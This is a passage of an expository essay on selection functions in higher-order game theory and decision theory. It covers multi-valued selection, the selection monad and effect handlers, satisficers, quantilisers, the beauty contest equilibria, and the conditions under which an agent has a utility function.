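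Letting both selection functions return sets of moves does not yield exactly the three plays. *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* (Hedges, 2014) used such selection functions for backward induction in certain games. Player 1's context must give one outcome for each move, but R may now lead to either 0 or 2, so the product needs a fixed rule for merging outcomes, such as taking the larger. Player 1 then accepts a set of moves, and the product returns each of them with every reply that player 2 accepts. In this game it must return either the whole of row R or none of it, so it cannot include (R, r) without (R, l).

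Bolt and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. For the product to give exactly the subgame-perfect plays with every player 2 and every outcome function, player 1 must accept the same moves in every context, which means player 1 has no preferences. In the game above, running the single-valued product once for each way player 2 could break the ties still finds all three plays.

The product of multi-valued selection functions can compute a larger set of plays, which Bolt and colleagues call rational. A play is rational if player 1's move is acceptable under some guess, right or wrong, about which acceptable replies player 2 will make. The play (R, l) is rational because player 1 may have guessed that player 2 would reply with r.

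For the product to give exactly the rational plays, player 1 must accept a move based on the merged outcomes if and only if they would accept it under some such guess. Argmax fails this test if the merging rule takes the larger number. Player 1 then accepts only R in the table above, although L would be the right choice for someone who expected l.

One selection function that passes keeps all the possible payoffs of each move and rejects a move only if its best payoff is worse than another move's worst. Since L gives 1 and R gives 0 or 2, player 1 accepts both, and all four plays remain. Bolt and colleagues showed that in longer games, this selection function leaves the plays that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, a standard method in game theory.

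Other variants replace the set of moves with something else. The talk *Selection Monad and Higher-Order Games* (Oliva, 2023) lists as current work a version with probabilities, for modelling players who choose badly or irrationally.

### Programs that choose to reduce a loss

A program that has to make a choice also has a context, since the rest of the program determines what each option leads to. Abadi and Plotkin (2020), in *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad*, built a small programming language on this idea. Programs in it can report losses as they run and call for a choice between two ways of continuing. The language always picks the optimal one, or the one that is optimal on average if chance is involved. Abadi and Plotkin acknowledged that this is unrealistic for programs that learn or play games, and left open how programmers could supply their own ways of choosing.

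*Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (Plotkin and Xie, 2025) answers this with a new kind of effect handler. An effect handler is code that specifies what an operation such as "choose" does. When the program calls for a choice, the handler receives two functions. One resumes the program with whatever value the handler picks. The other, the choice continuation, returns the loss each value would lead to. The choice continuation is a context whose outcomes are losses, and the programmer writes the selection function inside the handler.

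In their first example, a program asks for true or false and incurs a loss of 2 for true and 4 for false. The handler looks up both losses and resumes the program with true. Another example combines a handler that maximises the loss with one that minimises it, and so computes the play of a two-player game by backward induction.

A handler can also perform gradient descent by computing the gradient of the choice continuation at a model's current weights and resuming the program with the updated weights. This selection function does not find the best action, since the weights that minimise the loss may be far away. Another handler chooses the step size by comparing the losses that two sizes would produce.

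By default, the choice continuation counts every loss up to the end of the program, but programmers can make it stop sooner. Plotkin and Xie do this in the gradient descent example, so that each step uses only the error on the current piece of data. The same handler could choose different weights if its context also included the errors on later data. How many later losses affect such a program's choices therefore depends on the context it receives, and can't be determined from the selection function alone.

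## The view that agents should be described without utility functions

Plotkin and Xie's handlers let a programmer write any selection function. Economists usually use only argmax and attribute every difference between agents to their utility functions. If an agent seems to do something other than maximise, economists often redefine the outcomes until the behaviour maximises something. Hedges and colleagues object in *Higher-Order Decision Theory* that this describes a decision process that clearly did not take place. They propose writing down the agent's selection function directly, without assuming that it comes from a utility function.

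They keep argmax as a special case and don't try to settle which model suits which behaviour. Cleo Nardo goes further in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* (2023), arguing that we should treat an agent's utility function, if it has one, as something to discover.

### Good outcomes and acceptable actions

A multi-valued selection function returns all the actions an agent accepts, while a multi-valued quantifier, of type (X→R)→P(R), returns all the outcomes the agent considers good. These may include outcomes that no available action leads to. For example, someone may want a million dollars but have no way to get it.

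Every selection function ε determines a quantifier, which collects the outcomes of the acceptable actions:

ε̄(p) = {p(x) | x ∈ ε(p)}

One can also turn a quantifier φ into a selection function, by accepting every action that leads to a good outcome:

φ̄(p) = {x ∈ X | p(x) ∈ φ(p)}

Doing one and then the other does not always give back the original selection function. When the train and the bicycle would both get her there on time, the commuter who likes cycling accepts only the bicycle. Her only good outcome is therefore "on time", but both the train and the bicycle lead to it, so the resulting selection function describes someone who cares only about being on time.

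A selection function is closed if the round trip leaves it unchanged. Equivalently, whenever the agent accepts x in the context p, it also accepts every x′ that leads to the same outcome.

An agent is context-independent if the good outcomes depend only on Im(p), the set of outcomes that some action leads to. Suppose a driver has five routes and prefers the travel time closest to the average. In one context the routes take 20, 20, 20, 30 and 55 minutes, and in another they take 20, 30, 55, 55 and 55, so the attainable outcomes are 20, 30 and 55 minutes in both. A driver who averages these three numbers is context-independent, because the average is 35 and the good outcome is 30 minutes in both contexts. A driver who averages over all five routes is not, because the average is 29 in the first context and 43 in the second, which changes the good outcome from 30 minutes to 55.

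An agent can have either property without the other. The commuter who likes cycling is context-independent, because "on time" is her only good outcome whenever she can attain it, but she is not closed. The driver who averages over routes is closed but not context-independent.

Every agent with a utility function on outcomes has both properties, since argmax accepts exactly the actions whose outcomes have the highest attainable utility. The two properties are therefore necessary for a utility representation, but they are not sufficient.

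### Agents that no utility function on outcomes represents

The following agents all come from Hedges and colleagues or from Nardo. The last two columns show whether they are closed and context-independent.

| Agent | Actions accepted in context p | Closed | Context-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | {x : no x′ has p(x′) ≻ p(x)} | yes | yes |
| Second-most-expensive wine | {x : p(x) is the second-highest price in Im(p)} | yes | yes |
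| Satisficer with anchor s | {x : p(x) ≥ p(s)} | yes | no |
| Quantiliser with fraction q | {x : the share of actions better than x is below q} | yes | no |
| Honest up to a threshold T | the best legal actions, or the best of all actions if an illegal one pays more than T | no | no |
| Fixed-point agent | {x : p(x) = x}, or all of X if this is empty | no | no, if there are three or more outcomes |

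An agent with incomplete preferences accepts any action whose outcome is not worse than any other attainable outcome. The traveller who cannot rank the direct flight against the one with two stops accepts either, whether the indirect flight costs €80 or €75. To represent these choices, a utility function would have to give all three offers the same number, but when choosing between the two indirect flights, she accepts only the cheaper one.

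Hedges and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that people often have to choose before they have ranked all the alternatives. For Sen, maximising only requires choosing something not known to be worse than any other option. The same model fits an observer who knows only part of somebody's preferences, and a group, which may be unable to rank two outcomes even if each member can.

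The wine drinker always orders the second-most-expensive wine. From a menu with wines at €20, €30 and €45, he orders the one at €30, so a utility function on prices would have to rank €30 above €45. If the restaurant adds a wine at €60, he orders the one at €45, and the function would have to rank €45 above €30. He also needs a rule for menus with only one price, which have no second-highest. He can combine his rule with a preference. If he prefers Chardonnay to Riesling, he considers only the Chardonnays and orders the second-most-expensive.

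Hedges and colleagues concede that one could redefine the outcomes so that the diner maximises something, but they object that this builds in a claim about why he orders the wine. He may be following a habit, or he may have good reasons that the model leaves out. The selection function is compatible with both, since it records only which wines he would accept from each menu and does not explain his choice.

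Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. In Nardo's version, an action is good enough if it does at least as well as a fixed anchor option s, such as doing nothing. Suppose an employee will accept any job that pays at least as much as her current one. If her current job pays €3,000 a month and an offer pays €3,200, she counts both amounts as good. If the salaries are swapped, she counts only €3,200 as good, although the attainable amounts are the same. She always has an acceptable action because the anchor itself is acceptable, whereas somebody who insisted on €4,000 might have none.

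Hedges and colleagues model satisficing differently. They count an outcome as good if it lies within a fixed distance of the outcome of some ideal action. If the outcomes are sums of money, this excludes sums far above the ideal action's outcome as well as sums far below it.

A quantiliser accepts any option in the top fraction q of its options. With ten equally weighted options and q = 0.2, it accepts an option if fewer than two others are better, so without ties it accepts the best two. The original version, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, chooses at random and so returns a probability distribution, while Nardo's returns the set of acceptable options. Nardo mentions that satisficers might be a safer way to build AI than full maximisers.

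The honest agent can make money legally or illegally. Suppose the threshold is €100 and the best legal action pays €50. The agent takes the legal €50 over a fraud that pays €80, but commits a fraud that pays €200. Sen suggested modelling such people by removing the forbidden actions and maximising over the rest, but this cannot represent somebody who gives in when the reward is high enough. He also suggested attaching penalties to dishonest gains and letting the agent maximise the adjusted sums, though he warned that the resulting "as if" preference "need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference".

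This agent also shows why it can matter whether we describe someone by actions or by outcomes. Hedges and colleagues give only a quantifier here, which returns sums of money. If the best legal action and the fraud both pay €50, the quantifier returns €50, and both actions lead to it. If we accepted every action with a good outcome, the agent could commit the fraud for no extra money. To keep the agent honest, we have to write down the selection function itself, as in the table.

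### A vote in which two judges want to back the winner

The fixed-point agent can be defined only when actions and outcomes are the same things, as in an election where the agent votes for a candidate and a candidate wins. If p maps each action to its outcome, a fixed point of p is an x with p(x) = x. In the election, this is a vote for a candidate who wins if the agent votes for them. If there is no such vote, the agent accepts any vote.

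*Higher-Order Game Theory*, a 2015 paper by Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, places such agents in a variant of the beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes used to describe investors, who try to predict what other investors will favour. Three judges vote at the same time for contestant A or B, and the majority wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 each want to have voted for the winner, whoever that is.

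Nash equilibrium can be extended to these judges in two ways. The paper calls a profile a quantifier equilibrium if the actual winner is among every judge's good outcomes in that judge's unilateral context. A profile is a selection equilibrium if every judge's actual vote is acceptable in that context. This table gives the results for all eight profiles, with the votes in the order of the judges.

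| Votes | Winner | Outcome-based test | Selection equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | passes | yes |
| AAB | A | passes | no, judge 3 objects |
| ABA | A | passes | no, judge 2 objects |
| ABB | B | passes | yes |
| BAA | A | passes | yes |
| BAB | B | fails, judge 1 objects | no, judges 1 and 2 object |
| BBA | B | fails, judge 1 objects | no, judges 1 and 3 object |
| BBB | B | passes | yes |

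Consider judge 3 in the profile AAB. The other two votes are both for A, so judge 3's unilateral context is

p(x) = maj(A, A, x) = A

for either vote x, where maj returns the majority's choice. The only fixed point is A, so judge 3 accepts only a vote for A. Judge 3 voted for B, and AAB is not a selection equilibrium. But the only good outcome in this context is that A wins, and A did win. The profile therefore passes the outcome-based test, although judge 3 voted for the loser, which is the one thing judge 3 wanted to avoid.

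In ABB, the other two votes are for A and B, so judge 3 decides the result:

p(x) = maj(A, B, x) = x

Whichever contestant judge 3 votes for will now win, so a vote for either one is a fixed point. Judge 3 therefore accepts the vote for B, and so does judge 2, whose context is the same. Judge 1 faces two votes for B and cannot change the result, so argmax accepts either vote. Since all three judges accept their votes, ABB is a selection equilibrium.

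AAA and BBB are selection equilibria because no single judge can change the winner, and judges 2 and 3 both voted for the winner. In BAA, judge 2 or judge 3 could change the winner by switching votes, but would still have voted for whoever won. ABA is the same as AAB with judges 2 and 3 swapped. In BAB and BBA, judge 1's vote decides the winner. Judge 1 votes for B but prefers A, so these profiles fail both tests.

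Six profiles therefore pass the outcome-based test and four are selection equilibria. In all four, judges 2 and 3 vote alike. Hedges and colleagues call BAA and BBB implausible because judge 1 votes for B while preferring A. But argmax accepts every action when all actions lead to the same outcome, so ordinary Nash equilibrium also allows a voter to back the candidate they like less when their vote doesn't change the outcome.

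The outcome-based test misses the complaints of judges 2 and 3 because these judges count every attainable winner as good. If such a judge cannot change the winner, only one outcome is attainable, and the judge's acceptable vote leads to it. If the judge has the casting vote, both votes are acceptable, so both outcomes are good.

If judge 1 also stops caring who wins and only wants to back the winner, all eight profiles pass the outcome-based test. Only AAA and BBB are selection equilibria, because in each of the other six profiles one judge is outvoted and could have backed the winner by switching. Hedges and colleagues also consider three "punks", who each want to vote for the loser. All eight profiles again pass the outcome-based test, but the selection equilibria are now the six in which one judge disagrees with the other two.

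*Higher-Order Game Theory* proves that every selection equilibrium passes the outcome-based test, because an acceptable action has a good outcome by definition. The converse holds when every player's selection function is closed. If the actual outcome is good for a player, then some acceptable action leads to it in that player's unilateral context. The player's actual action leads to the same outcome, so it is also acceptable when the selection function is closed. Since argmax is closed, both tests reduce to Nash equilibrium for players who maximise their own payoffs.

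The proof shows that the difference between the tests comes from closedness, and the beauty contest confirms it. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* attributes the difference to context-dependence instead. With two contestants, the judges who want to back the winner count exactly the attainable outcomes as good, so they are context-independent, but with three contestants they are not. If every vote elects the contestant it names, all three outcomes are good. If a vote for A elects A, but a vote for B elects C and a vote for C elects B, only A is good, although all three can still win.

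Hedges and colleagues had not expected the two tests to differ. They noticed the difference only when they wrote a program that checked every profile of these games and printed the equilibria.

### Changing the rules without changing the players

A modeller can also give judges 2 and 3 ordinary payoffs, 1 for backing the winner and 0 for backing the loser. The payoffs then depend on how everybody voted, not only on who won. *Higher-Order Game Theory* objects that the modeller has to work out the winner of each profile, compare it with each judge's vote, and enter the result by hand. This is easy for three judges, but with twenty there are more than a million profiles. A reader of the finished table also sees only ones and zeros, and has to work out from them what the judges wanted.

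With selection functions, the description of a game consists of an outcome function q, which gives the result of each profile, and a selection function for each player. If the contest now goes to whoever gets fewer votes, only q changes, and nobody has to recompute any payoffs. When the other two judges cast one vote for A and one for B, a judge's vote for A elects B and a vote for B elects A. This context has no fixed point, so the judge accepts either vote. If both other votes are for A, then B wins whatever the judge does, so the judge votes for B.

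The same paper builds selection functions out of simpler ones. In one example, a husband and wife each choose between the ballet and a football match. Both want above all to be together, and after that the wife prefers the ballet and the husband the football. Let ε_c select the actions that put them in the same place, and ε_b the actions that take the wife to the ballet. The wife's selection function selects the actions that ε_c and ε_b have in common if there are any, and otherwise those that ε_c selects. The husband's is the same with football in place of ballet. The game has two selection equilibria, one with both at the ballet and one with both at the football.

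Now suppose they agree that if he goes to the football and she is not there, he must join her at the ballet. This changes only the outcome function. When he chooses football, she can now choose ballet and have both his company and the event she likes, so she no longer accepts football. This removes the only equilibrium he preferred. Both equilibria of the new game end with the two of them at the ballet, though in one he goes to the football first.

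This example supports modular descriptions better than it supports giving up utility functions. Its outcomes record where each spouse ends up, so a utility function on them could give the wife 2 if both are at the ballet, 1 if both are at the football and 0 otherwise. That function would also stay the same when the rules change. The example of the judges is a stronger argument for giving up utility functions, because no utility function on {A, B} represents somebody who wants to back the winner.

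### Putting the preferences inside the agent

Nardo applies the same separation to agents whose preferences we don't know. A robot chooses an action from X, and the context p: X→W maps each action to the state of the whole future it leads to, where W is the set of these states. We know that the robot maximises something, but not whether it is the number of paperclips, c: W→ℝ, or the number of happy humans, h: W→ℝ.

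On what Nardo calls the subjective account, the payoffs are real numbers and the robot applies argmax. We don't know whether the robot's situation is the context c∘p or the context h∘p. On the objective account, the payoffs are states of the world and the robot faces p in either case. We don't know whether its selection function takes p to argmax(c∘p) or to argmax(h∘p). Both accounts predict the same actions.

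The robot's selection function now has type (X→W)→P(X), which does not involve numbers. Some selection functions of this type can be written as argmax(v∘p) for some utility function v: W→ℝ and others cannot, so the type alone does not determine whether an agent has a utility function.

One can also replace argmax here with another selection function on real numbers. For instance, an agent might accept every action whose score is within 5 points of the best. The size of the scores then matters, which it doesn't for a maximiser. If two actions score 10 and 7, the agent accepts both, but if we double the scores to 20 and 14, it accepts only the better one.

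Nardo suspects that this generality will help in understanding how training produces agents. An untrained neural network does not maximise a utility function over states of the world. If training eventually makes it do so, which is not certain, the network probably passes through stages in which it chooses in other ways, and a theory of training would have to cover those stages too.

Nardo gives four reasons for preferring the objective account. The objective account matches the physical situation, since the robot corresponds to the selection function and its surroundings correspond to the context. On the subjective account, all maximisers have the same selection function, which, taken literally, would mean that a robot that makes paperclips and a robot that makes people happy are the same agent in different environments.

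Nardo also thinks the subjective account encourages a mistaken view of values, in which the world contains utilities that all rational agents seek, so agents in conflict must disagree about the facts. On Nardo's view, the world contains paperclips and happy humans but no utilities. A reader replied that people who call something a utility maximiser can always specify the utility function, for instance by calling it a paperclip maximiser. That seems right, and Nardo does say the problem arises only if one reads the account too literally.

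The argument from experiments is stronger. On the objective account, we can learn the context by studying the robot's surroundings, without knowing its preferences. We can learn its selection function by placing it in different surroundings and watching what it does. On the subjective account, the context includes the robot's preferences, so an experimenter cannot set the context. Nardo grants that this makes no difference when we already know the preferences, as with chess players or shoppers looking for low prices. It matters for AI systems because their preferences are much of what we want to find out.

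Such experiments could take a very long time. The commuter has only eight contexts, but an agent with ten actions and ten outcomes has ten billion. Each observation also reveals only one of the acceptable actions. Nardo counts a model as refuted if the agent chooses an action outside the set that the model returns, so no choice could refute a model that accepts every action. If we assumed that the agent had a utility function, 45 comparisons would be enough to rank the ten outcomes, but Nardo wants to find out whether it has one.

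Another reader noticed that a selection function also applies to only one set of actions. If the buses stop running, a utility function on {on time, late} still determines whether a commuter accepts the train, the bicycle or both, but a selection function on {train, bus, bicycle} does so only if we add a rule for leaving an action out. Nardo suggests pretending that the unavailable action leads to an outcome the agent would never choose if it had an alternative. This works for argmax, but not for an agent who accepts anything better than average. If the two remaining actions score 5 and 4, the average is 4.5 and only the 5 is acceptable. Pretending that the unavailable action scores 0 lowers the average to 3, which makes the 4 acceptable too.

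Nardo's remaining reason is that the objective account does not use real numbers, much as the philosopher Hartry Field tried to restate Newtonian physics without numbers in *Science Without Numbers*. Nardo sees a practical benefit in this, because a computer can store a context with n actions and m outcomes in about n log₂ m bits, or three bits for the commuter. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, so a context whose payoffs are arbitrary real numbers needs infinitely many bits, and no physical agent could take it as input.

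A reader correctly objected that this comparison is unfair. A utility function on finitely many outcomes takes finitely many values, and these can be whole numbers because only their order matters to a maximiser. The commuter's utilities are 1 and 0, so a context made of utilities also takes three bits. Infinite memory becomes a problem only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, for instance when they vary continuously, and then the objective account has the same problem. The reader also suspected that most of the agents in Nardo's post maximise some utility function, if one is free to choose it.

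## The view that utility functions already cover these agents

If we may describe outcomes however we like, we can find a utility function for any agent that always accepts at least one action. For the commuter who likes cycling, we can replace each outcome p(x) with the pair (x, p(x)), so that "on time" splits into "on time by train", "on time by bus" and "on time by bicycle". We then give "on time by bicycle" utility 2, the other two utility 1, and every way of being late utility 0. A commuter who maximises this function cycles if the bicycle will get her there on time, otherwise accepts any option that will, and accepts any option at all if they would all make her late.

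Pairs also work for the judge who wants to back the winner. The judge's utility is 1 if the vote and the winner match and 0 if they don't. For the agent who is honest up to €100, the utility of any sum can be its amount, except that illegal gains of €100 or less count as −1. A fraud that pays €80 then has lower utility than a legal €50, while one that pays €200 has higher utility.

A utility function on pairs of wine and price can't describe the man who orders the second-most-expensive wine. If three wines cost €20, €30 and €45, he orders the €30 wine. If the price of the €20 wine then rises to €60, he orders the €45 wine. The other two wines haven't changed, so the function would have to rank each above the other. Similar contradictions arise for the satisficer, the quantiliser and the agents with incomplete preferences.

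A sceptic can cover them too by replacing the outcome p(x) with (x, p), the action together with the whole context. The wine drinker's outcome is then "the €30 wine from a menu where the others cost €20 and €45". If u(x, p) is 1 when the agent accepts x in the context p, and 0 otherwise, then maximising u reproduces any total selection function.

This works for every agent, which is a problem because no behaviour could then count against the claim that the agent maximises something. Each outcome (x, p) occurs in only one context, so the agent's choices in one context don't restrict the utilities in another. The commuter has 3 × 8 = 24 such outcomes, and each of her 5,764,801 possible ways of choosing maximises some utility function on them.

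The claim that she maximises a utility function on pairs is less empty, because "on time by train" occurs in four of her eight contexts. Suppose she never cycles, takes the train when the train and the bus would both be on time or both be late, and takes the bus otherwise. No utility function can produce these choices, because it would have to rank "on time by train" above "on time by bus", "on time by bus" above "late by train", "late by train" above "late by bus", and "late by bus" above "on time by train".

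### Turning a game into payoffs

The same method works for games. Suppose each player i has a total selection function εᵢ. In *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, Hedges and colleagues define a second game with the same actions. In each action profile, player i's payoff is 1 if εᵢ accepts player i's action in that player's unilateral context, and 0 otherwise. They prove that the Nash equilibria of the second game in which no player randomises are exactly the selection equilibria of the first.

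In a selection equilibrium every player gets 1, the highest possible payoff, so nobody can gain by switching. In any other profile, some player i gets 0. Let p be player i's unilateral context. Since εᵢ is total, it accepts at least one action x′ in p. If player i switches to x′, the context is still p, because it depends only on what the others do. Player i now gets 1, so the original profile was not a Nash equilibrium.

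Totality matters because player i needs an acceptable action to switch to. Consider an employee who accepts only jobs that pay at least €4,000 a month, when the best offer is €3,200. Her utility is 0 whatever she does, so every action is a Nash equilibrium of her one-player game, although she accepts none of them.

In the beauty contest where judge 1 prefers A and the other two judges want to vote for the winner, only judge 3 objects to the profile AAB, so the payoffs are (1, 1, 0). Judge 3 can raise their own payoff to 1 by voting for A.

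The payoffs preserve the equilibria but little else. In the profile ABB, judge 1 gets 1 although B wins, because judge 1 could not have changed the result. (Hedges and colleagues' table instead gives judge 1 a payoff of 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, which leads to the same equilibria.) The payoffs can be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player accepts only defection in every context, so each gets 1 if both defect and 0 if both cooperate, even though in the original game both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

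Hedges and colleagues mention an advantage of the conversion. Even if a finite game has no selection equilibrium, Nash's theorem guarantees that its converted version has an equilibrium where players may randomise. However, the probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the sizes of the payoffs, and the choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. Suppose that in matching pennies the row player wins €3 if both coins show heads, €1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. For the row player to be willing to randomise, the column player must show heads a quarter of the time, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. After the conversion, both kinds of match pay 1, and the column player shows heads half the time.

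### Replies to the sceptic

Hedges and colleagues object that the modeller must recalculate the payoffs for each new game. If the contestant with fewer votes wins, the payoffs at AAB change from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). B now wins, which suits judge 3 but not judge 1, who could have made A win by voting for B. Judge 2 still gets 1 because neither vote would match the winner.

Hedges and colleagues propose that a computer do this recalculation, which they compare to compiling, or translating a human-readable program into machine instructions. A sceptic can also avoid recalculating by using a utility function on pairs, since the judges who want to back the winner get 1 when their vote matches the winner under either voting rule. Hedges and colleagues reply that the outcome function must then change for everybody, because it has to return the votes as well as the winner. This seems a minor drawback,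 since judge 1's utility function can ignore the votes. The objection is stronger for the wine drinker, because a utility function on pairs does not work for him.

Hedges and colleagues also object in *Higher-Order Decision Theory* that the modeller has to solve the agent's problem first. Once an economist has filled in a judge's payoffs, the judge only has to choose between 1 and 0, so the economist has done all the judge's thinking. They contrast this with the economist Thomas Sargent's description of rational expectations, in which the people in a model should be able to forecast and maximise as well as the economist who built it.

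We cannot use u to predict what the agent will do in a context we haven't studied, because to calculate u(x, p) we must already know whether the agent accepts x in p. With an ordinary utility function, we can make such predictions. If we know that a commuter only wants to be on time, for example, we can predict what she will do when the train drivers strike. But a selection function that is just a list of observed choices has the same defect as u. We can predict the wine drinker's order from a new menu because we know the short rule "second-highest price", and the type (X→R)→P(X) does not guarantee that any short rule exists.

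Short rules can also show what different agents have in common. In an example from Hedges and colleagues, two people who want to meet for lunch each choose a restaurant. Each accepts a restaurant if going there means meeting the other. The judge who wants to back the winner follows nearly the same rule, but the similarity is easy to miss when comparing two tables of ones and zeros.

Amartya Sen's objection concerns what the numbers mean. The utility of −1 for small frauds implies that the honest agent would rather have nothing than €80 from a fraud. Perhaps so, but she may also want the €80 very much and refuse it because she follows a rule. Sen accepted that an "as if" preference reproduces the right choices, but thought that "the sociology of the phenomenon calls for something more". Hedges and colleagues add that if social norms change, the modeller has to rewrite the "as if" utilities.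 (This is a weaker point, because the honest agent's selection function also contains a list of illegal actions, which would have to change too.)

Economists who regard a utility function as a summary of choices, not a claim about desires, can accept everything Sen says and keep using utility functions. On their view, a selection function is no closer to the agent's real motives than a utility function is. The two descriptions then differ in which behaviour they rule out. A utility function rules out none if we may choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour, but it rules out much if we have to fix them in advance.

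### When a utility function on fixed outcomes exists

Let X and R be finite, with at least as many actions as outcomes. Then for any non-empty set S of outcomes, there is a context in which the attainable outcomes are exactly those in S. Let C(S) be the set of outcomes of the actions the agent accepts in that context. If the agent is context-independent, C(S) is the same for every such context, and if the agent is total, C(S) is never empty. For the wine drinker, C({€20, €30, €45}) = {€30}.

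Sen formulated two conditions on a choice function like C:

- α: if r is in C(T), then r is also in C(S) for every smaller set S ⊆ T that contains r.
- β: if r and s are both in C(S), and S ⊆ T, then C(T) contains both of them or neither.

Someone who always wants the lowest fare satisfies both. The cheapest fare in Europe is also the cheapest from its own airport, and if two fares tie as the cheapest from one airport, either both are the cheapest in Europe or neither is.

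A selection function has a utility representation on R if and only if it is total, closed and context-independent, and its choice function satisfies α and β.

The easy direction is to show that maximisers have these properties. With finitely many actions, at least one is always best, so maximisers are total, and we have already seen that they are closed and context-independent. An outcome that is best in a set is still best in any subset that contains it, which gives α. If r and s are both best in S, they have the same utility, so in any larger set containing S, both are best or neither is, which gives β.

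For the other direction, we construct the utility function. The first three steps follow Dean's economics lecture notes, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*.

1. Write r ⪰ s if r is in C({r, s}). This ranks every pair of outcomes, because C({r, s}) is never empty.
2. The ranking is transitive. Suppose r ⪰ s and s ⪰ t, but not r ⪰ t. If r were in C({r, s, t}), then by α it would be in C({r, t}), which contradicts our assumption. If s were in C({r, s, t}), then by α it would be in C({r, s}) along with r, so by β, r would be in C({r, s, t}) too, which we have just ruled out. If t were in C({r, s, t}), the same argument would show that s was too. So C({r, s, t}) would be empty, which is impossible.
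3. C(S) contains exactly the top-ranked outcomes in S. If r is in C(S), then by α it is in C({r, s}) for every s in S, so r ⪰ s. Conversely, suppose r ⪰ s for every s in S, and pick any s in C(S). By α, s is in C({r, s}), and r is there too, so by β, r is in C(S).
4. Let u(r) be the number of outcomes s for which r ⪰ s. Higher-ranked outcomes get higher numbers, and tied outcomes get the same number.
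5. In any context p, the agent's good outcomes are therefore the attainable ones with the highest utility. Since the agent is closed, it accepts every action that leads to one of them, so ε(p) = argmax(u∘p).

With two actions and three outcomes the theorem fails, because no context makes all three outcomes attainable at once. An agent could choose a over b, b over c, and c over a without violating α or β. Dean (2015) uses such a cycle in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* to show that choices from pairs are not enough, and notes that choices from all sets of two or three are enough. Three actions are therefore enough for the theorem, however many outcomes there are.

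Closedness rules out every single-valued selection function with two or more actions, because when all actions lead to the same outcome, a closed agent accepts all of them. For an agent of Garrabrant's type (A→B)→A, we can instead ask whether the action it chooses is always one of the best under some utility function. As Dean points out, the answer is trivially yes if outcomes can tie, since a constant utility function fits any choices. If no two outcomes may tie, such a utility function exists exactly when the outcome the agent obtains depends only on which outcomes are attainable and its choice function satisfies α. Condition β then holds automatically, because C(S) never contains two outcomes.

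### Which condition each agent breaks

| Agent | Condition broken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on €4,000 | totality | accepts nothing when the best offer is €3,200 |
| Likes cycling | closedness | accepts only the bicycle when the train would also be on time |
| Backs the winner, two contestants | closedness | accepts only a vote for A when A wins regardless |
| Honest up to €100 | closedness and context-independence | accepts €50 when fraud pays €80, but €80 if the sums are swapped |
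| Satisficer with an anchor | context-independence | accepts €3,000 or €3,200, but only €3,200 if her current job already pays that |
| Quantiliser | context-independence | accepts the second-best outcome only if few enough actions lead to the best |
| Second-most-expensive wine | α | orders the €30 wine, but orders the €20 one if the €45 wine runs out |
| Incomplete preferences | β | accepts the direct flight or the €80 one, but rejects the €80 one when a similar flight costs €75 |

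α and β are not defined for context-dependent agents, because the same set of outcomes can lead to different choices. Hedges and colleagues give another example, a traveller who is indifferent between three beaches and picks the one with the most highways leading to it, in case of traffic jams. If the beach she picks has three highways and another has one, swapping their highways changes her choice, although she can still reach all three beaches.

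Utility functions describe some satisficers but not others. Someone who accepts any job that pays at least €3,000, or any job at all if none pays that much, satisfies every condition, because she maximises a utility function that is 1 for salaries of at least €3,000 and 0 for the rest. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, models satisficing by weakening α. He shows that this is equivalent to dropping the assumption that people fully perceive their own preferences among the available options.

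The three agents in the table that are not closed (the cyclist, the judge and the honest agent) all have a utility function on pairs (x, p(x)). They care about the action as well as the outcome, and the pair includes both. But the wine drinker, the satisficer, the quantiliser and the agent with incomplete preferences care about how an outcome compares with the alternatives, which the pair leaves out.

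### How few selection functions qualify

We can count how many selection functions remain as we add each condition.

| Conditions | 2 actions, 2 outcomes | 3 actions, 2 outcomes | 3 actions, 3 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 81 | 5,764,801 | about 6.6 × 10²² |
| … and closed | 9 | 729 | about 4.6 × 10¹³ |
| … and context-independent | 3 | 3 | 189 |
| … and α | 3 | 3 | 49 |
| … and β | 3 | 3 | 13 |

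With two actions and two outcomes, there are four contexts, and a total selection function assigns one of three non-empty sets of actions to each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 such functions. With three actions and three outcomes, there are 27 contexts and seven non-empty sets of actions, so there are 7²⁷ functions. The last row gives the number of ways to rank the outcomes. Two outcomes have three rankings, including the tie. Three outcomes have 13 rankings, of which six have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last place, and one has all three outcomes tied.

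The 189 in the last column is the number of possible choice functions for a closed and context-independent agent with three outcomes. Such an agent chooses a non-empty subset from each of the three pairs and from the full set. Each pair has three non-empty subsets and the full set has seven, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189. With only two outcomes, α and β exclude nothing, because only one set contains more than one outcome.

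These numbers depend on the choice of outcomes. With two actions and two outcomes, utility functions on R represent 3 of the 81 total selection functions, those on pairs (x, p(x)) represent 51, and those on (x, p) represent all 81. Each of the 30 that utility functions on pairs (x, p(x)) cannot represent leads to a cycle like the one for the train and the bus.

The counts measure how much more someone asserts by saying that an agent has a utility function on three given outcomes than by saying only that it has the type (X→R)→P(X) and always accepts something. They do not measure how common maximisers are among people, animals or programs, because agents are not drawn at random from all selection functions. Most of the 6.6 × 10²² selection functions follow no rule that anyone could state briefly.

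To prove that some process produces utility maximisers, we therefore have to specify R and explain why the agent ignores differences between actions with the same outcome, why it ignores which action leads to which outcome, and why its choices from different sets of outcomes are consistent with each other. A theorem that starts from a preference order on outcomes, as coherence theorems usually do, already assumes that the agent is closed and context-independent. With three actions and three outcomes, those two assumptions exclude all but 189 of the 6.6 × 10²² possibilities, so the theorem only has to prove the step from 189 to 13.

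## The view that an agent is an open part of a larger game

The wine drinker's selection function describes what he would order from each menu, but not where the menu came from or what the restaurant does with his order. In a game, each player's choice helps to create the other players' contexts.

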